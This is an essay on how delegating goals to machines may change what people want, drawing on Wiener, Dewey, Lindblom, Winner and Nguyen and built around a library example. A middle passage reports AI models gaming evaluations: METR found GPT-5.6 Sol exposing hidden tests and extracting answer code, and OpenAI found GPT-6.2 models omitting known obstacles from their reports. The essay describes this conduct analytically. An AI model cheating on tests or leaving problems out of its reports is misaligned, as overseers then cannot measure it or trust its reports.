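# Delegating goals to machines: whether it changes what people want, and what is left for people to do

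## Goals, stated objectives and delegation

People delegate a goal to a machine when they put what they want into a form the machine can act on and let it choose at least some of the steps. Programs that order stock and AI systems that write software on request both work this way. The machine may fail to do what its owners want, a danger engineers have discussed since at least 1960. The owners may also come to want something else, because they had to state their aim or because they no longer pursue it themselves. These two outcomes are easy to confuse because in both the result differs from what the owners first had in mind.

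A public library's board, for example, wants to serve its readers and buys software to order books. The software needs a number to work with, so the board tells it to maximise loans. The board's goal is what it wants, including how it weighs one aim against another, such as stocking more copies of a popular thriller against buying a history of the town that four people a year will ask for. A goal need not be put into words, and the board may never have written those weights down. The stated objective is what the machine is given, which here is "maximise loans" but elsewhere may be a rule, a score or an instruction in plain English. Loans are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure.

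The library is the principal, meaning the person or body on whose behalf the machine acts, whoever types the instruction. Delegation means leaving the pursuit of a stated objective to a machine that chooses at least some of the steps. The board has delegated because the software chooses which titles to order, whereas a librarian who reads a table of loans and picks the books herself has not. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a stated objective with little step-by-step instruction. It might also compare suppliers, place the orders and chase late deliveries.

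The board picked loans because they mostly, though not always, rise and fall with service to readers. A thriller that goes out every week brings in more loans than a reference work that readers consult at a table and never take home, so software that correctly maximises loans will buy the thriller. The specification problem is the difficulty of stating an objective so that a machine that satisfies it also achieves the goal behind it.

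### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this problem in a lecture in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, using checkers programs as evidence. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by weighting factors such as the pieces it would gain or lose and the mobility of the pieces, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning version also goes back over the record of past games and changes the weights to those that best separate won games from lost ones. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, learning programs clearly outplayed the people who had programmed them.

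Such a program cannot choose what counts as playing well. In his later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener defined a learning system as one that adjusts itself to improve its performance by a given criterion of merit. In checkers the criterion is easy to supply, because winning by the rules is also what the player wants. But even in checkers, a proxy for winning can fail. Wiener noted that the programs were clumsy at finishing off an opponent because they kept to one strategy throughout, and a strategy based on the value of pieces becomes less relevant once the board is nearly empty.

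Outside games, the criterion is much harder to supply. Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of launching a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, so its makers would have to use a war game with rules for scoring victory. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival. Wiener also gave the more ordinary example of a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

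In both cases, the objective was wrong and the mistake was discovered late, and Wiener gave as much attention to the delay as to the mistake. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the charm that stops the broom, he might have drowned while searching. Wiener also compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no feedback from them about where his limbs are. He therefore wrote that where a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to step in, we had better be sure that the purpose put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

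That demand assumes there is a real desire to check the imitation against. Wiener assumed that this desire exists before the machine starts and is still there when it finishes. In his examples, the factory owner wants to stay solvent throughout, and the country wants to survive, however the war game is scored. Near the end of the paper he came closer to doubt when he wrote that a scientist must keep re-examining the belief that science serves the human ends he has at heart, but he did not call for re-examining the ends themselves.

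The assumption is reasonable for Wiener's cases. An owner ruined within months has little time to start valuing bottles for their own sake, and his ruin makes it hard to overlook the gap between what he asked for and what he wanted. The assumption is weaker when the arrangement lasts for years and the machine does well enough that nobody is shocked. For example, the board of a library whose book loans are rising has no bankruptcy to remind it of what it wanted.

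### The specification problem in current AI systems

The specification problem remains even as machines become more capable. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that would take a person between a few minutes and a full day.

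The model sometimes did what METR classes as cheating. On one task, it put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended on how these attempts were counted. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which the tasks give reliable readings. Excluding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, but removed the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

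The tasks rewarded a passing submission, and METR wanted to know what the model could do. A submission could pass without telling METR that. METR's own goal stayed fixed throughout: its staff noticed the gap, set the score aside, and judged from other benchmark results and the long-run trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

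The result is only partly the failure that Wiener described in 1960, though *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, treats it as nothing more. METR's definition of cheating includes both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. A bug that nobody foresaw is a gap in the stated objective, which is Wiener's problem. But when a model does what its instructions forbid, it has failed to follow the stated objective, and better wording may not fix that. METR does believe that the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the way people state the task is probably part of the trouble.

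METR has since turned to longer and less tidy work. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful; models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These details come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The article's explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined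 or slow to appear.

Today's AI agents accept instructions in ordinary language, so the library's board could stop using loans as the objective and write "serve our readers well" instead. That would remove one proxy, but the board still wouldn't have specified how many thrillers the town history is worth, and no program can readily check whether readers are served well.

The board would also depend on the agent's own account of how the work had gone. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to leave known obstacles out of such accounts. A board in that position resembles Wiener's ataxia patient, and it could learn little from a year without reported problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish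 that a model is reliable across settings.

### Four effects of delegation

Suppose the library's software has run for some years and the shelves now hold many thrillers and few reference works. At least four things may have happened, separately or together.

- Mistranslation: the stated objective differs from the goal, while the goal stays as it was. The board still wants what it always wanted, and "maximise loans" was a poor way of putting it.
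- Reweighting: a person gives competing aims different weights because a machine is involved in the decision. When a librarian did the buying, the board set aside money for the few readers who needed large print. Now that software does it, the board gives those readers less weight against the many, although their needs and the prices are the same.
- Replacement: the stated objective comes to be wanted in place of the goal it stood for. The board now cares about loans as such. It turns down a reading room that would serve readers well, because people who sit and read borrow nothing.
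- Disengagement: a person keeps the goal in name but cares about it less, or does less for it, because a machine formulated or pursued it. "Serving our readers" remains in the library's charter, and nobody on the board asks any longer whether the readers are served.

Mistranslation does not change what the principal wants, but reweighting, replacement and disengagement do. Writing a better objective will not undo those changes, because the board would base the new objective on what it now wants.

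One way to tell these cases apart is to show the board good evidence that readers are going home without what they came for. A board that has only mistranslated its goal will be dismayed and will rewrite the instruction. A board that has changed how it weighs its goals may answer that it already knew and accepts the trade-off. If the board now wants loans instead of service, it will consider the evidence irrelevant. A disengaged board will agree that the result is unfortunate but do nothing about it.

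Real cases will be harder to tell apart. An uncorrected mistranslation can become a replacement as members who remember the original purpose retire and new ones learn the job from the loan figures. Disengagement is the hardest of the four to establish, because doing less is often sensible. A board that stops choosing books because the software chooses them well may care about its readers as much as before. Reduced effort is evidence of a changed goal only if the board also fails its readers in ways it could easily have noticed and corrected.

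### When a changed decision shows a changed goal

Researchers cannot observe goals directly. They observe decisions, such as what people buy or tell a machine to do, and these depend on beliefs and circumstances as well as wants. If the board cuts its reference budget by two thirds after a year with the software, its goal may have changed, but researchers would need to rule out three other explanations before concluding that it has.

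The board may cut the budget because it has better information. The software's records might show that readers hardly ever opened the reference works, and a board with the same aims as before would then make the cut too. Wiener retells a similar case from "The Monkey's Paw" by W. W. Jacobs, in which a talisman grants a man three wishes. He asks for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory. He wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he wishes the ghost away. His last wish reverses the one before it, but he need not have come to care about anything new, because he has learned what the talisman does. Beliefs about the machine also count as information, since a board may leave local history out of its instructions only because it expects software to choose such books badly. The test is to give the same information to a board that still buys through a librarian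 and see whether it makes the same cut.

A clumsy interface can produce the same change. If the ordering form has a field for loans but none for books consulted on the premises, the board's instruction reflects the form. Researchers can test for this by letting the board state its objective another way, such as in free text, or by having it instruct a human buyer through the same form. If the cut disappears with a better form, the original form caused it.

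Or most of the board may have preferred popular fiction all along, while librarians with other ideas did the buying. Having to state an objective would then have revealed the preference without creating it. This is the hardest explanation to rule out, because many principals have never recorded their weights before a machine requires them. Ruling it out takes a measurement from before the software arrived, and a comparison with similar libraries that put their aims in writing for a human buyer. The comparison also matters because goals can change without a machine. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that in real workplaces goals may evolve while people work on a project.

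## Can choosing goals be separated from carrying them out?

If people's goals change as they work towards them, someone who hands the work to a machine may keep a goal that doing the work would have changed. How much that matters depends on whether people can choose a goal well without pursuing it themselves. Many writers in philosophy, economics and public administration have held that one party can choose the goal and another can find a way to reach it, without either job affecting the other. Critics from John Dewey onwards have answered that people work out what they want partly by finding out what it takes to get it.

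### The case for separation

David Hume gave the classic statement in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason discovers facts and traces causes to their effects, but cannot by itself move anyone to act. A passion, Hume's word for desires and emotions alike, supplies the end, and reason finds the means. He thought a passion could be unreasonable only if it rested on a belief in something that does not exist or on a mistake about how to get what the person wants. In both cases the belief is at fault, and the passion gives way once the person sees the error. A man who wants a fruit because he expects it to taste good stops wanting it when someone convinces him that it does not. On this view, a person who changes their mind during a task is correcting a belief, and whoever carries out the task can supply the correction.

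Herbert Simon, who studied decisions in organisations and helped found artificial intelligence research, adopted this division. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he separated the factual elements of a decision, which people can test against experience, from the value elements, which they cannot. Most decisions contain both. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) he called reason "a gun for hire" that can serve any goal, good or bad.

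The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had meanwhile given the division a mathematical form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They considered a person who ranks gambles over possible outcomes. Suppose the ranking is complete, so that the person can compare any two gambles, and transitive, so that whoever ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. If it also meets two conditions on how preferences respond to probabilities, then there are numbers, called utilities, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. For an action a, that is

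EU(a) = Σ p(x | a) · u(x),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x, p(x | a) is the probability that a leads to x, and u(x) is the utility of x. The principal supplies u. Anybody with good information can supply p and do the sum.

The library's choice between a thriller and the town history works the same way. Suppose another copy of the thriller would bring 50 loans a year, and the history, at the same price, would bring four consultations. If the board values one consultation at w loans, the thriller scores 50 and the history 4w, so the history scores higher when w is above 12.5. The software can supply the numbers of loans and consultations, but the board has to supply w. The formula also accounts for the effects of the means used, because x is a complete description of what happens, including the money spent and anything broken along the way.

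In *The Study of Administration* (1887), Woodrow Wilson applied the division to government. Wilson, a political scientist who later became US president, wanted the country to build a competent civil service without giving up popular rule. He argued that politics sets the tasks and administration carries them out in detail. For example, the legislature passes a general tax law, and officials assess and raise the tax. He thought the two so distinct that he could learn from a monarchist who ran a public bureau well "without changing one of my republican spots." According to *Classical Formulations*, a study of this doctrine, scholars treat Wilson's essay and the work of Frank Goodnow as the doctrine's classics.

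Wilson's essay is less strict than the doctrine. He denied that he was separating will from deed, because an administrator "should have and does have a will of his own" in choosing means. He drew the line between "general plans and special means", and admitted that it runs irregularly through every department of government. *Administration as a civic institution in the political thought of Woodrow Wilson* finds a "constitutive" conception of administration in his other works and lectures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials are mere instruments.

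### Dewey's ends-in-view

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey rejected the division between choosing goals and carrying them out. He argued that when something is wrong or missing, people form an end-in-view, a result that they foresee and use to direct what they do next. To judge whether an end-in-view is good, a person has to ask what it would take to reach it and what else those steps would bring about, and the answers change the end. Someone who wants a house by the sea but finds that it would take the money for her children's schooling may come to want a smaller house, or none.

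Dewey borrowed an example from Charles Lamb's comic essay on the origin of roast pork. In the essay, people discover the taste when a house burns down with pigs inside, and from then on they build houses, put pigs in them and burn them down. Dewey argued that if the value of an end did not depend on the means, nobody could call this absurd, since the people get exactly what they aimed at.

A follower of von Neumann and Morgenstern can easily call it absurd to burn down a house for roast pork. The people in the story value houses as well as pork. A full statement of their utilities would rank dinner with the house standing above dinner in the ashes, and anyone who maximised it would build an oven. So the story need not involve any change of ends. "Get roast pork" left out most of what they wanted, which is the specification problem again. Dewey's real disagreement, which the fable cannot settle,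 is about whether the full ranking exists before people start to work out what getting dinner involves. He thought that they mostly build it as they go.

Dewey also proposed measuring how much people value an end by the care they take over the means to it, whatever they say about it. This measure suits a person who acts for herself, but not a board that takes less care over its books only because good software now chooses them. He had made a more modest claim in *Educational Values*, a chapter of his *Democracy and Education* (1916), that a student who has never enjoyed arithmetic for its own sake will make poorer use of it as a tool, because she will miss some of what it can do. Similarly, board members who have never chosen books may not know what else book-buying could do for the town, so they could not include it in their instructions.

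### Making a vague end specific

In Dewey's examples, a person starts with a fairly definite end and then learns what reaching it would involve. Three later philosophers questioned whether people usually have a definite end to begin with. They were disputing Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal.

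Aurel Kolnai took the opposite side in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962). If two means to the same end differ in nothing that anybody cares about, choosing between them is a technical matter. Deliberation starts when the means affect other things the person choosing wants. She is then weighing ends against each other, even if she says she is looking for the best means.

In "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975–76), David Wiggins argued that Aristotle meant more by "means" than causes. A person who wants an interesting holiday has only a vague description of what she wants, and she has to work out what would count as one. Petrol would help her get to the Pyrenees, but walking there would be the holiday itself, not a cause of it. Wiggins argued that she cannot look for ways to bring the holiday about until she has settled on something of this kind.

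Henry Richardson explained how to make an end more specific without abandoning it, in a 1990 article and then in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Roughly, a new end specifies an old one if everything that satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one, and the new end adds relevant detail about where, when, how or for whom. "Serve our readers by keeping every book printed about the town" specifies "serve our readers", but "maximise loans" does not, because loans are only a proxy for service. A person can reason about a proposed specification by checking how well it fits her other commitments.

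More than one specification may fit the same aim. Two boards that agree to "serve our readers" could end up with a children's library and an archive, and neither would contradict that aim. An executor that works out the specifics therefore decides part of the goal without disobeying anyone.

Economists can model this by dropping the assumption that preferences are complete, as Robert Aumann did in 1962. In later versions, a principal has a set of acceptable utility functions instead of a single one. If the library's board has never compared its two kinds of reader closely, it might accept any value of w from 5 to 20. The town history would then score between 20 and 80, while the thriller scores 50. The software can reject a purchase if some other purchase scores higher at every acceptable value of w. But it needs a specific value of w to choose between these two books, and the board doesn't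 have one.

### Officials and organisations that find their goals by acting

In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) drew on the daily work of officials to compare two ways of making policy. He imagined an administrator who has to form a policy on inflation. In the textbook method, the administrator lists all the relevant values, such as full employment, reasonable business profit and the protection of small savings, and works out how much of each is worth giving up for more of another. He then compares every possible policy, including the abolition of prices and markets, and picks the one that attains the most value. In the simpler method, he aims to keep prices level, lets a few other goals such as full employment complicate that aim, and disregards most other values. Lindblom describes the choice of values and the analysis of policies as "closely intertwined" in the simpler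 method.

Lindblom gave the example of an official who has to move tenants out of condemned buildings. The official wants to empty the buildings promptly, find the tenants suitable homes, avoid friction in the areas that receive them, and persuade people instead of forcing them. He cannot say in advance how much friction a week's delay is worth, partly because the answer depends on how much delay and friction there already is. But given two plans, one slightly faster and one that causes slightly less friction, he can say which he prefers, and in choosing he also decides how much friction the time saved is worth.

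Lindblom offered examples but no measurements. In *Incrementalism*, Bendor nevertheless judges that Lindblom's critique of the textbook method has held up well. One of the critique's main premises is that individuals have a limited capacity to think through complex problems. Computers have eased that limit, since a machine can compare far more policies than an official could in 1959. But calculation cannot produce a rate of exchange that nobody holds. A faster search may even find more pairs of plans between which the principal has no preference yet.

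James March, an organisation theorist who had written with Simon, went further in "The Technology of Foolishness" (1971). He held that people discover many of their goals by acting, and recommended that they treat goals as hypotheses to try out. Someone who acts only on the goals she already has will be slow to find better ones, so she should sometimes do things she has no good reason for yet. In a 1978 paper, March added that a rational choice involves two guesses, one about what will happen and one about how the person will feel about it. A machine may well improve the first guess. But a person can check the guess about her own feelings only by experiencing the consequences, and delegation may keep her from seeing them.

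Simon himself moved towards this position. In a later edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he discussed designing without final goals and compared it to oil painting, where each patch of colour gives the painter new ideas.

### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Deciding, in his terms, is calculation, which a programmer can in principle write as a program. Choosing is a matter of judgement, in which a person draws on her own experience to compare things that have no common measure. Weizenbaum concluded that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as those of judges and psychiatrists, even if computers could perform them.

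In the library, setting w at 10 is a choice, and buying the thriller because 50 is more than 40 is a decision. The distinction is useful if somebody notices when a task changes from one to the other. Ordering software in Weizenbaum's time couldn't run without an explicit weight, so its owners had to notice that there was a choice to make. An AI agent given a plain-language instruction will buy one of the two books whether or not the board has set a weight, and the order form will look the same in both cases.

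### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, treat choosing and pursuing goals as two parts of one ability. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Nobody controls the sunrise, which happens without anyone's help, or whether they win a fair lottery, since no method wins reliably. Controlling other things is not enough to achieve a goal, as a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will stay hungry.

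They arrange goals in a hierarchy. Strategic goals are long-term and loosely defined. Tactical goals support them and are more definite, and operational goals are the procedural steps whose success or failure is usually easy to see. Above all of these are ideals, which explain why someone has the other goals and may rest on values the person never consciously chose. The level of a goal depends on whose goal it is. For example, hiring a driver is an operational goal for a delivery company, but taking the job may be strategic for the driver.

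Chin and colleagues' main example of a division of labour that works is the delivery company. The company sets routes and schedules, and the driver decides how to drive and unload. The company influences him through constraints and incentives, such as a bonus for meeting a target. His wish to learn the guitar doesn't matter to the company as long as he practises in his own time. Chin and colleagues express control as a function f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s for pursuing it, and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. An entity can control one goal but not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other, so the company can control timely delivery without controlling how the driver handles the truck.

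This arrangement works less well when circumstances change. If bad weather closes the road, somebody has to decide whether to send the goods by another route, send them late or cancel the delivery, and that depends on what the company wants from its deliveries. Some ways of transporting the goods would cost more than the job is worth. Chin and colleagues therefore treat the ability to reset goals as necessary for control. A tourist who refuses to leave his planned route to the airport when traffic is bad may miss his flight and lose the whole holiday.

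The function treats the goal and the system as separate inputs, but another part of the paper gives a reason to doubt that they are independent. Chin and colleagues write that when an entity gains capacity, its goals "can often fundamentally shift", because states of the world that seemed unthinkable come within reach. Their example is wealth, which widens what people can plausibly pursue and so reshapes what they desire. An AI agent also adds capacity, so getting one might change the goal, which the political theorist Langdon Winner called reverse adaptation. But the wealth example does not establish that goals change. A woman who buys a piano after an inheritance may have wanted one for thirty years, in which case her goal is the same as before.

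### One delegated task at three levels

Imagine the library's board gives an AI agent £20,000 and tells it to make the local history collection easier to use. The board has chosen a strategic goal.

At the tactical level, the agent has to decide what "easier to use" means. It could pay for longer opening hours, a better catalogue or scanned copies on the web. Longer hours would help people who live nearby, while scans would also help the descendants of emigrants in Canada. The agent picks scanning because it reaches the most people per pound, which treats a reader in Canada as equal to a reader in the town. The board may well approve, but it had never considered whether the two should count equally.

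At the operational level, the agent has to decide how to scan. The contractor can scan bound volumes by hand for 40p a page, or cut off the spines and feed the loose sheets through a machine for 10p a page. The budget will pay for 50,000 pages if the volumes stay intact, or 200,000 if they don't. The agent also has to decide whether to start with the maps, which readers request most often, or the old poor-relief ledgers, which are cheaper to scan but name families whose grandchildren still live in the town. It must therefore weigh the number of pages against the survival of the books, and convenience against the privacy of neighbours, in decisions that appear to be only about means and on which the board gave no instructions.

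If the board's members would always have objected to cutting up the books, then the instruction did not express their goal correctly. But they may have had no view on the matter. In that case, they had not placed any value on keeping the books intact that the instruction could misstate or the machine could change, and the agent decided a question their goal had left open. What the members want may still change afterwards, for example if they see the new website's visitor numbers and begin to think of pages online as the point of the collection.

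### Revised ends or better reports

A defender of separation can reply that the agent should have asked before cutting the spines. The agent can report the fact that cutting gives 200,000 pages and not cutting gives 50,000, let the board choose, and then go back to work. Some designs for AI systems build this in by letting the principal revise the objective while the machine pursues it.

Most of the arguments against separation are compatible with that remedy. The pork-eaters need somebody to tell them what a house costs. Wiggins's traveller can choose among three holidays that an agent has described to her, and Lindblom's official can compare two plans that someone else drew up. If these arguments are right, people form some of their preferences only when they see the options, so an instruction given once at the start is not enough, but it does not follow that they have to do the work themselves.

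March's argument leads in that direction, as does Dewey's remark about arithmetic. If people acquire some of their wants only by doing a task, reading a report of it cannot replace doing it. A board member who had spent a winter turning the pages of the ledgers might have come to care about the handwriting and the bindings, but a colleague who reads "40p a page" sees neither. Neither Dewey nor March tested whether people come to want things this way. A test would compare people who did a task with people who received full reports of it, and check whether their aims diverged. The result would surely vary with the task, since few people find new aims in tasks such as filling in a tax return.

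A scanning job involves thousands of small choices, more than the board can rule on, so the agent has to pick which ones to report. To pick well, it must already know what the board would mind, which is what the reports were meant to show. Requiring the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible would save the bindings. But the board might still never notice the decision to count Canadian readers equally, which the rule wouldn't cover because the board could reverse it at any time. An agent may also leave out things the board would plainly want to know, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models sometimes did.

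The board could instead constrain the agent with detailed rules. But according to Chin and colleagues, rules that keep a subordinate's goals in line with the organisation's usually also make the subordinate less able to deal with surprises. A company that restricts its knowledge workers too closely may get worse solutions from them, and so lose control of the aim the restrictions were meant to protect.

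### The comparison with human staff

People have delegated work to servants, clerks and generals for thousands of years, apparently without losing control of their aims. Wilson relied on this when he compared government to a household. He wrote that housekeeping does not require anyone to cook dinner herself, and that "the cook must be trusted with a large discretion" over the fires and ovens. He wanted public opinion to act as an "authoritative critic" that supervises policy without interfering in the daily choice of means. The public can do this only if it knows whom to blame, so he favoured giving wide powers to identifiable heads of department over dividing power among many people.

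Wilson's comparison is a good answer to the claim that a person cannot delegate a task and keep the goal, because the household still wants dinner and still judges it. But a critic can reply that the arrangement works because of what the cook already knows and cares about. Nobody has to tell her that guests should not wait until midnight or that one of the children hates fish, and she asks when the butcher has sent the wrong joint. She fills gaps in the household's goal all day, and the household rarely notices because she fills them much as it would have. Wilson required something similar of officials, whose good behaviour was to consist in "steady, hearty allegiance" to the government's policy. An official with that allegiance has adopted the end as well as the means. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), Richardson argued that government agencies cannot avoid specifying the vague aims that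 legislatures give them, so citizens need ways to take part in the agencies' reasoning.

Critics can also question how well employers and governments kept their aims after they took on staff. Both went on stating those aims, but hardly anyone measured how they weighed one against another before and after. Wilson himself described a drift over three generations, involving no machines, in which the first regards an institution as "a makeshift approximation" to a principle, the second honours it as the nearest possible approximation, and the third worships it as the principle itself.

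The arguments of Dewey, Wiggins and Lindblom don't depend on whether a person or a machine carries out the goal. If delegating to an AI agent changes people's goals more than delegating to a clerk does, it must be because agents differ from clerks in some way. An agent might ask fewer questions, fill far more gaps in the same time, or fill them in ways that no one on the board would have thought of. An agent could also change people's goals less, for example if it has read twenty years of the board's minutes and can guess the members' wishes better than a new clerk.

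## Arguments that tools and measures replace the goals they were meant to serve

An agent that guessed the board's wishes well would still report something back to the board, such as visitor numbers or a count of pages scanned. Several writers have argued that people who use a tool or a measure for long enough come to want what it delivers instead of what they adopted it for. Dewey described ends becoming more sensible as people learn about the means, whereas Langdon Winner and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describe ends becoming narrower.

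### Winner's reverse adaptation

Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, used the term reverse adaptation for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." In the ordinary idea of tool use, a person has an end in mind, picks a suitable tool and judges the result by the original end. Winner thought that this rarely describes large technical systems, because hardly anyone follows such a system from its design to its results. Most people only consume what it produces, and the people who work in it adjust to what it requires.

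Winner's simplest example is speed reading. More words per minute and better comprehension are sensible aims for someone with a pile of reports to get through, but someone who applies them to all reading stops reading slowly and pausing to think. Winner notes that Nietzsche advised readers to take a walk and ponder what they had read. Winner complained that people had begun to apply speed and efficiency, which are good standards for some tasks, to leisure, learning and conversation as well.

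Winner drew on other writers to explain how this happens. The psychologist Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young people, held that modern society demands so much problem-solving and self-control that these habits come to govern the whole personality, at the expense of play and feeling. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, on whom Winner relied most, argued that when societies make decisions, they treat ends such as happiness or justice as settled and concentrate on finding the best technique, by which he meant any efficient method, not only machinery. In his account, people eventually stop debating the ends and redefine them to suit the techniques they have. For example, a wish to get about becomes a wish for a car and a need for motorways.

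The American sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote in his foreword to the English translation of Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1964) that technique turns ends into means, because people keep valuing a thing only if it helps them get something else. It also turns means into ends, because know-how acquires "an ultimate value" (quoted by Mars Hill Audio). Merton had described part of this in 1940 without reference to machines. He argued that officials trained to follow rules strictly come to value the rules for their own sake, which he called the displacement of goals.

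Winner's remarks on measurement come closest to the library's case. Any method of measuring how well a technique works captures some things and misses others. He pointed to the computer-scored multiple-choice examinations that American colleges used in selecting students, which didn't test writing. According to an official of the testing organisation, teachers warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the basic examination left it out.

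Winner also applied the idea to whole organisations. After the Moon landings, NASA had a huge staff and no comparable mission, and it proposed a space shuttle, planetary expeditions and colonies on asteroids. Winner thought each proposal rested on the same argument, that the country should not let the team fall apart. Power companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis.

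Not all of these examples involve a changed goal. A commuter who wants a car only to get to work still has the same goal and would sell the car if a good tram line opened. NASA's engineers may have wanted interesting work all along. A teacher who drops essays because of what colleges will ask for may still think essays are just as valuable. The speed reader who can no longer enjoy a slow book is a better example of replacement, but Winner gave no evidence of how common such readers were.

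He denied that technology had broken away from human wants altogether, and he offered the growing importance of reverse adaptation as a hypothesis. He proposed testing it by working out how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending went on ends that people had chosen independently and how much on ends that the systems had generated, but he didn't carry out the test.

### Nguyen's value capture

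Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a narrower process and gives conditions for it. Value capture happens when:

- an agent, which may be a person or a group, has values that are rich, subtle or still forming;
- the agent's surroundings, often an institution, contain an explicit version of some value, typically one that is simplified, standardised or numerical;
- that version, unaltered, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in the relevant part of life.

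Nguyen opens with a holiday in Europe that a relative took with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. But he heard about their behaviour second-hand, and they may simply have put their health first.

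Using a number does not by itself amount to capture. Suppose a woman wants to feel less stiff after years at a laptop, and she counts her steps for a few months. If she then asks whether her body feels better, and would stop counting if it didn't, the step count is a proxy that she controls. It is also not capture when someone learns to love jazz from a friend and then develops his own taste, because he has changed the value he adopted.

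Nguyen separates wholesale capture, in which people describe their values differently, from application capture, in which they keep the old words but define them by a metric. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her articles by its citations. Both are forms of replacement, but a questionnaire about values would not detect the second. Application capture also differs from disengagement, because the academic may be working harder than ever.

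Nguyen also counts people who had not yet worked out what they valued and took a ready-made measure as a shortcut. Here the measure fills a gap instead of replacing an existing goal. The library's board would be in this position if it adopted the supplier's standard performance score as its idea of a good library without ever having compared its two kinds of reader.

If the board wrote "maximise loans" itself, Nguyen's definition would not strictly apply, because it requires the value to come from outside. He uses a related term, value swamping, for when people help write a shared target and then let it dominate. In a lightly fictionalised example, humanities teachers at his university wanted to defend their departments. Nguyen wanted to push for creative work and varied intellectual interests among new staff, but the group settled on 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation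 of people of colour. A changing set of representatives could track those figures for years. The group chose these narrower targets itself, because many people had to understand and use them.

Nguyen argues against value capture on the grounds that people live better when they adjust their values to their own experience. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance on the standard scale of difficulty and dreaded his climbing days. He enjoyed the sport again after he began to look for elegant climbs and to do them with control. The people who designed the scale could not have made that adjustment for him. Agreeing to a measure in advance doesn't solve this problem, because agreement doesn't make the measure fit the person any better. Nguyen accepts that a shared measure is sometimes worth using despite this drawback, for instance when millions of people have to coordinate on vaccination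 or carbon emissions.

### Why people adopt scores as values

Institutions have practical reasons to prefer crude measures. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter, who compared two English measures of land. A hide was the amount that would support an average family, so it was smaller where the soil was good, while an acre is the same size everywhere. A king who gave each soldier a hide would have given each enough to live on. But only people who knew the district could say how large a hide was there, and a distant official couldn't run a system that depended on them. Even well-meaning large organisations therefore use measures like the acre.

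Individuals are under no such pressure, and Nguyen gives other reasons why they come to care about these measures. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe a claim that is easy to process, even when the only thing making it easier is a more legible typeface. Nguyen suggests that numbers have the same advantage because they are so familiar. People can also explain a number to anyone, but few can explain why a sour cabbage casserole comforts them. A clear target is also pleasant to have, because people don't have to weigh their children against their hobbies, and they can see at the end of the day how they did.

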